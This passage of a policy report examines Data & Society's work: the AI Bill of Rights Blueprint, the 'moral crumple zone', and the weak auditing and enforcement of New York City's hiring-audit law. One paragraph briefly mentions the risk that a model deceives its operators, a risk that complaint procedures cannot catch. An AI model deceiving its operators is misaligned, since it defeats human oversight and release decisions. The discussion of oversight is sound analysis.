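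Data & Society became more visible after the Blueprint's publication. In the institute's *How to Read the White House's Blueprint*, Haven called the document "a call to action". Its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023) urged the government to apply the Blueprint in every federal agency and to ban AI where the harms are too great. That year the MacArthur Foundation gave the institute $40,000 for work on implementing the Blueprint. By the first anniversary, Data & Society's *Celebrating the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* could list two of the Blueprint's authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, as a senior policy fellow and a board member. Neither had given the institute as an affiliation on the 2019 paper, so these titles make its part in the Blueprint look larger than it was.

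President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) says that the order and the budget office's guidance to agencies built on the Blueprint. Venkatasubramanian co-wrote the paper, so this is not an outside judgement. ChatGPT, released about two months after the Blueprint, had also made AI a much more urgent subject in Washington.

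President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed another aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In April the budget office replaced its guidance, although it kept a requirement for impact assessments of some systems. The Blueprint had no legal force, so there was nothing to repeal. It is now in the online archive of the Biden White House.

### The moral crumple zone

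The Blueprint's fifth protection, access to a human, does little good if that person has no real control and serves only to absorb the blame, as what Elish called a "moral crumple zone". The concept came from Intelligence and Autonomy, a project Elish worked on with Tim Hwang. The MacArthur Foundation funded the project with a $400,000 grant in 2014 to develop principles that would apply across medicine, finance, transportation and security.

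One of Elish's main cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The computer treated the very low speed readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. It sounded again when he lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

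Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots. Elish argued that automation had taken away their practice at flying and then returned control to them at the worst moment. The French investigators found that the pilots had made serious errors, but they also criticised the training and the design of the warnings, so the official inquiry spread responsibility more widely than the term would suggest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in 1983 how automation leaves operators with the hardest tasks and less practice at them. Elish added the question of who benefits when the operator takes the blame.

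Commentators have since applied the term to self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a machine for hours and reacting within seconds.

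### The argument about AI safety

The sociotechnical argument has also entered debates on AI safety. Some researchers use that term for keeping deployed systems reliable and safe for people, and others for keeping advanced AI under human control. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) was an early attempt to apply the traps to this field. It said that AI safety and related subfields were liable to fall into the formalism trap, and that safety researchers considered ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner".

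Data & Society took up the theme in 2024 with a policy brief by Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf and a reading list on why AI safety needs a sociotechnical approach. It recommended both at its anniversary. De Troya and colleagues connected the argument to system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how organisations prevent accidents. In their example, software that recommends jobs is safe only if caseworkers can correct its mistakes, applicants can complain and regulators can punish violations, and removing bias from the algorithm provides none of these safeguards.

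Vertesi and colleagues were more hostile in a 2026 paper that reunited two of the traps paper's authors. They described a "safety decoy", meaning talk of safety that draws critics towards technical details and away from the companies' growing wealth and power. They argued that warnings about human extinction help AI companies present themselves as best placed to prevent it. This may be true of some companies, but who gains from the warnings has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

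By 2026 the argument was well established at FAccT and among researchers already sympathetic to it. It had less influence on AI companies, if Vertesi and colleagues are right that those companies still treat safety largely as a technical matter. It also applies less well to the risk that a model will deceive its operators than to unfairness in court, where the outcome depends on the judge as much as on the score. Deception depends far more on the model, and a complaints procedure will not detect it. Institutions still matter for preventing harm from deception, because somebody must have the authority to stop a release when a test goes badly.

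### boyd's complaint about the critics

boyd has also criticised her own side. In boyd and Doyuran (2025), *A Sociology of Dragons*, an interview recorded in November 2024, she said that many of her peers had embraced "just as much of a deterministic and inevitability logic" as the technology industry. Determinism here is the belief that a technology fixes its own effects on society. A critic who says that AI is bound to destroy jobs or democracy agrees with the industry that its course is settled and disagrees only about whether to welcome it. boyd's counterexample was the bicycle, a textbook case in the sociology of technology because early bicycles took several forms and different groups of riders wanted different things. She complained that the documentary *The Social Dilemma* treated it as though only one design had been possible.

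boyd named no scholars, which makes the charge hard to check. It is certainly not true of everyone. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, wrote that even powerful technologies "do not determine their own applications or outcomes" and cited economists who think that AI's effect on jobs depends on how people design and use it. The Blueprint had taken the same view, and the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) called the harms of automated systems "deeply harmful" but "not inevitable".

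boyd's later work with Vertesi comes close to the fault she described. Vertesi and colleagues argue that debates about job losses, consultation with affected communities, safety research and much regulation all end up strengthening the AI industry. If nearly every form of criticism helps its target, it is hard to see what would count as resistance. They deny that the outcome is fixed and suggest stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on capital gains and rules like the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant companies deal with others.

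These proposals go well beyond the traps paper. In 2019 boyd and Vertesi wanted engineers to consider the judge who uses a score as well as the score itself. By 2026 they wanted researchers to look at investors and the ownership of data centres. They now think fairness in a particular algorithm "means little" amid such large inequalities of power. That view also challenges Data & Society, which has spent years assessing and auditing algorithms one at a time.

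## Impact assessments and New York City's hiring-audit law

Data & Society has studied two ways of holding people to account for what their algorithms do. An algorithmic impact assessment examines and documents whom a system may harm and how, before or during its use. An algorithmic audit tests a system against a stated standard, such as the four-fifths guideline in hiring. The institute's researchers published a guide to impact assessments in 2021, and in 2024 they helped show that New York City's law on hiring audits was not working.

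### How an impact assessment works

The idea comes from environmental law. Since 1970, federal agencies in the United States have had to describe a major project's likely effects on the environment before they approve it. Selbst proposed a similar statement for predictive policing software in a 2017 law article, and AI Now published a framework for public agencies in general in April 2018. Suppose a city wants software that flags benefit claims for fraud investigators. AI Now's framework would require five things:

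1. The welfare agency writes its own assessment of the software, including how a wrongful flag could hurt a claimant.
2. It arranges for outside researchers to examine the system.
3. It publishes its plans and its assessment before it acquires the software.
4. Residents comment, and the agency answers them.
5. People who find the assessment inadequate, or whom the software harms, can challenge the agency.

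The timing of the third step is important because an agency that has already paid for software has a reason to defend it.

In 2021, Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* compared five older kinds of assessment, which cover city budgets, the environment, human rights, data protection and privacy. The researchers found the same ten parts in all of them. Applied to the invented fraud software, the parts settle these questions:

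| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm backs the assessment? |
| Actors and forum | Who must explain the software, and who can judge the explanation? |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment? |
| Time frame | Does it happen before launch or after something goes wrong? |
| Public access | Who can read it? |
| Public consultation | Whose views must the assessors seek? |
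| Method | How do they predict the software's effects? |
| Assessors | Who does the work, and how independent are they? |
| Impacts | What do they measure? |
| Harms and redress | What do claimants suffer, and how can they get it put right? |

The guide's main argument is that an impact is not the same as a harm. The rate of wrongful flags is an impact because someone has chosen to measure it, while the harm is that a family cannot pay its rent. Whoever chooses the measurements also decides which harms count, and can leave out those that are awkward or hard to quantify.

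One of the guide's examples is from Menlo Park, California, where the city council had to decide in 2016 whether to allow a large development. Consultants converted its effects on schools, policing and jobs into costs and revenues for the city. This let the council compare very different effects, but a household forced out by rising rents would barely affect the city's budget. Similarly, an assessor can measure how often facial recognition misidentifies people, but even a perfectly accurate system could frighten people away from a protest.

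The researchers also argued that companies cannot hold themselves accountable. They used the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, under which accountability requires someone to explain their conduct to an outside body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A company that audits itself voluntarily may learn something useful, but it is still judging its own conduct.

AI Now had already called for outside review, publication and a right to challenge. Data & Society added a way to find the weak points in any such scheme and warned that complete paperwork can still miss the harm. It declined to recommend a particular design, arguing that no single process would suit every system. That is reasonable, but it leaves most of the work to the officials who have to write the rules.

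### Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that such a tool is in use.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor finds the share of each group that advanced and divides it by the share for the most successful group. In an invented example, 400 people apply for a job:

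| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

Overall, 40% of women and 47.5% of men advanced, which gives women a ratio of 0.84. The ratio for black applicants is also 0.84. Both are above the four-fifths guideline of 0.8, so an auditor who looked only at sex and race separately would miss the low ratio for black women. The law also requires auditors to report ratios for combinations of sex and race.

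If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median. This can mislead when an employer interviews only the top few applicants, because two groups can score above the median at the same rate but reach the top scores at very different rates.

The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The hope was that publicity would push employers towards fairer tools and that applicants would avoid the worst ones. Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

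Data & Society did not design this system. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) traced it to a long campaign by civil rights advocates and the city government, and examined 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Some of the researchers had commented alongside civil society groups. Many of those groups wanted the city to drop a phrase that limited the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted the phrase to stay, and the city kept it.

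### The search for audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports, then checked what employers had published. For *Null Compliance*, they recruited 155 Cornell students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice, including 11 that had posted both.

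The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, based on how they use them. If two companies buy the same résumé-scoring software, the law covers one that gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions and an interview 40%, but not one that weighs the two equally. An applicant cannot tell which company is covered. An employer for which the students found no audit might also use no such software, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted an audit that the students missed.

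The employer might also be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is complying. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. The law may have worked as intended in that case, but nobody knows whether the human decisions that replaced the tools were fairer.

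The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, since publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation would be $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more.

### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* gave more direct evidence for this suspicion. Groves, of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, and her colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Several auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths guideline.

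The interviews also showed how easily an audit can go wrong. The law places duties on employers, but the software vendors usually hold the data, and some refused to share it or cited confidentiality agreements. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed half were women because about half the population is. Another auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

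The auditors also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on fixing the problems, and some certified that others had done the work properly. Several thought working closely with a client improved the audit, while others thought an auditor who gave advice was no longer independent. Financial auditors in the United States face strict limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no comparable rule.

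These accounts come from people who sell audits and would gain from a stricter law, and some auditors declined to take part. But those who did have no obvious reason to invent stories about their own clients hiding results.

*Auditing Work* won Data & Society a best-paper award at the 2024 FAccT conference. Metcalf and Briana Vecchione of Data & Society worked on both *Auditing Work* and *Null Compliance*, but the lead authors came from elsewhere. The accountants' society NYSSCPA summarised the press coverage in *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), which called *Null Compliance* "the Cornell study", although it quoted Metcalf.

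A later study by outsiders reached similar conclusions about the law. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report on 116 audits that they spent more than a year collecting for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is consistent with the nine low ratios in 386, because the later sample was much larger and an audit counts toward the 53% if even one of its many ratios is low.

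Their more serious finding was that in 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Suppose 50 more people had applied for the invented job without giving either. If all 50 were black women and none advanced, the true ratio for black women would be 0.47. If all 50 advanced, it would be 1.13. Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accepted that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

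Some of the audits relied little on data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one auditor used a random-number function to generate the scores.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement during the law's first two years "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's complaint line to ask about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

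Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU. The Cornell publication was probably *Null Compliance* or its data. This is the best outside evidence that officials used research in which Data & Society took part. But the companies were on the list because they had published audits, so the city's review could not find employers that had published nothing. The research had identified this lack of published audits as the main problem.

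Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. They say the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and to get technical help, but not to look for violations proactively. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to do so, but the Comptroller said the department had the power and rarely used it.

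Enforcement may now be getting tougher. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from November, the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive action from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The warning concerns the department's work in general, which includes many other laws.

### AI Now's case against audits

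AI Now had made a broader objection in 2023, a few months before the city began enforcing the law, arguing that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI. It said audits treat bias as a technical fault that a company can repair, and don't address whether anyone should use the system. They also put much of the work on researchers and advocates, who have far less money than the companies they examine. Large technology companies can shape the standards and sell the auditing tools, so a growing market for audits may add to their power. AI Now wanted companies to prove that their products were safe before selling them, and it called for bans on some uses and stronger competition law.

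New York's experience supports much of this. Vendors lobbied for a narrow law, employers chose whether it applied to them, and the audited companies paid their auditors. Such audits can make a product easier to sell without making it fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its features were free of "any biases", although the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

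But most of these faults come from the way the city wrote the law. Wright and colleagues proposed covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the score, and putting all audits in one public collection. They also suggested a minimum acceptable ratio. Under those rules, an employer could not exempt itself by lowering a score's weight from 60% to 50%, and a missing audit would be much stronger evidence of a breach. The missing data and the conflict over who pays the auditor would remain.

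Audits can also support the stronger remedies that AI Now prefers. A government that wants to ban a hiring tool needs evidence that it discriminates, and without Local Law 144 Gerchick and colleagues would have had no published audits to study. AI Now's political argument is more persuasive than its methodological one, because legislators who have passed an audit law may feel that they have dealt with the problem even if, as in New York, the law let most employers decide that it did not apply to them.

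The two institutes disagreed less than this suggests. Data & Society had warned in 2021 that voluntary audits did not amount to accountability, and its researchers later documented the failure of a compulsory scheme. Other researchers have taken up the practical lessons. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a study of software that the Dutch student-finance agency used, cites Groves and colleagues on the difficulty of getting data and the dispute over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

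### The turn to community-led assessment

Data & Society created the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) in response to the weaknesses of technical audits. The lab tries to involve the people a system affects in deciding what to assess. This approach follows from the 2021 guide, since people who help choose the measurements are more likely to have the harms they face counted.

The lab worked with the city of San José, California, and the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. It gave city technology departments materials for evaluating AI and consulting residents. Data & Society's *Our Impact* says the project "reached millions" and helped spread resources to more than 900 governments and public bodies. It does not explain how the institute counted the millions, or say how many of the 900 used the materials or changed a decision because of them. An example of a city cancelling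 a purchase after hearing from residents would be better evidence than either number.

The lab's claims are also in some tension with its aims. The 2021 guide said that no one process would work everywhere, but the institute now describes its materials for cities as "turnkey", or ready to use. Ready-made forms are a sensible way to help a small city with no specialists, but they may encourage officials to fill in the boxes without talking to anyone. The institute's researchers know about this problem, and Young, Singh, Metcalf and others published a paper in 2024 on the conflict between participation and scale.

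In 2026 the institute followed the lab with AI Civics, a programme that Young directs. Its first partner is the Digital Public Library of America, which works with libraries across the country. The programme is too new to have shown results, but it aims to teach people how to influence local decisions about AI, including in schools and workplaces, and to build a national coalition for this purpose.

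### Federal guidance

Data & Society has also said that federal guidance on agencies' use of AI adopted methods it had advocated. The White House budget office published a draft in November 2023 and the final memo in March 2024. Before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety, agencies had to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team evaluate it. For systems that affected rights, they also had to look for discrimination, consult affected communities and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

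These requirements match what the institute had asked for, but many others had asked for the same things. In 2018, AI Now had proposed assessments with public comment. In 2019, members of Congress introduced a bill that would have required companies to assess their algorithms, and Canada's government issued a directive requiring its departments to do so. Biden's executive order of October 2023 then required the budget office to include practices from the Blueprint and from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. These practices included public consultation and checks for discrimination. The budget office would almost certainly have required impact assessments without Data & Society.

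The memo was also weakest on the most distinctive part of the institute's argument. It allowed an agency's own staff to do the independent evaluation and its chief AI officer to waive the requirements after giving written reasons, so by the 2021 guide's standard the agency was still judging itself.

The Trump administration's April 2025 replacement kept impact assessments, testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for what it called "high-impact" AI, along with a requirement to seek feedback from users and the public. It dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination, and the right to opt out of some systems in favour of a human. Assessors still had to consider civil rights, but with much less instruction on how to do so. Agencies had a year to comply.
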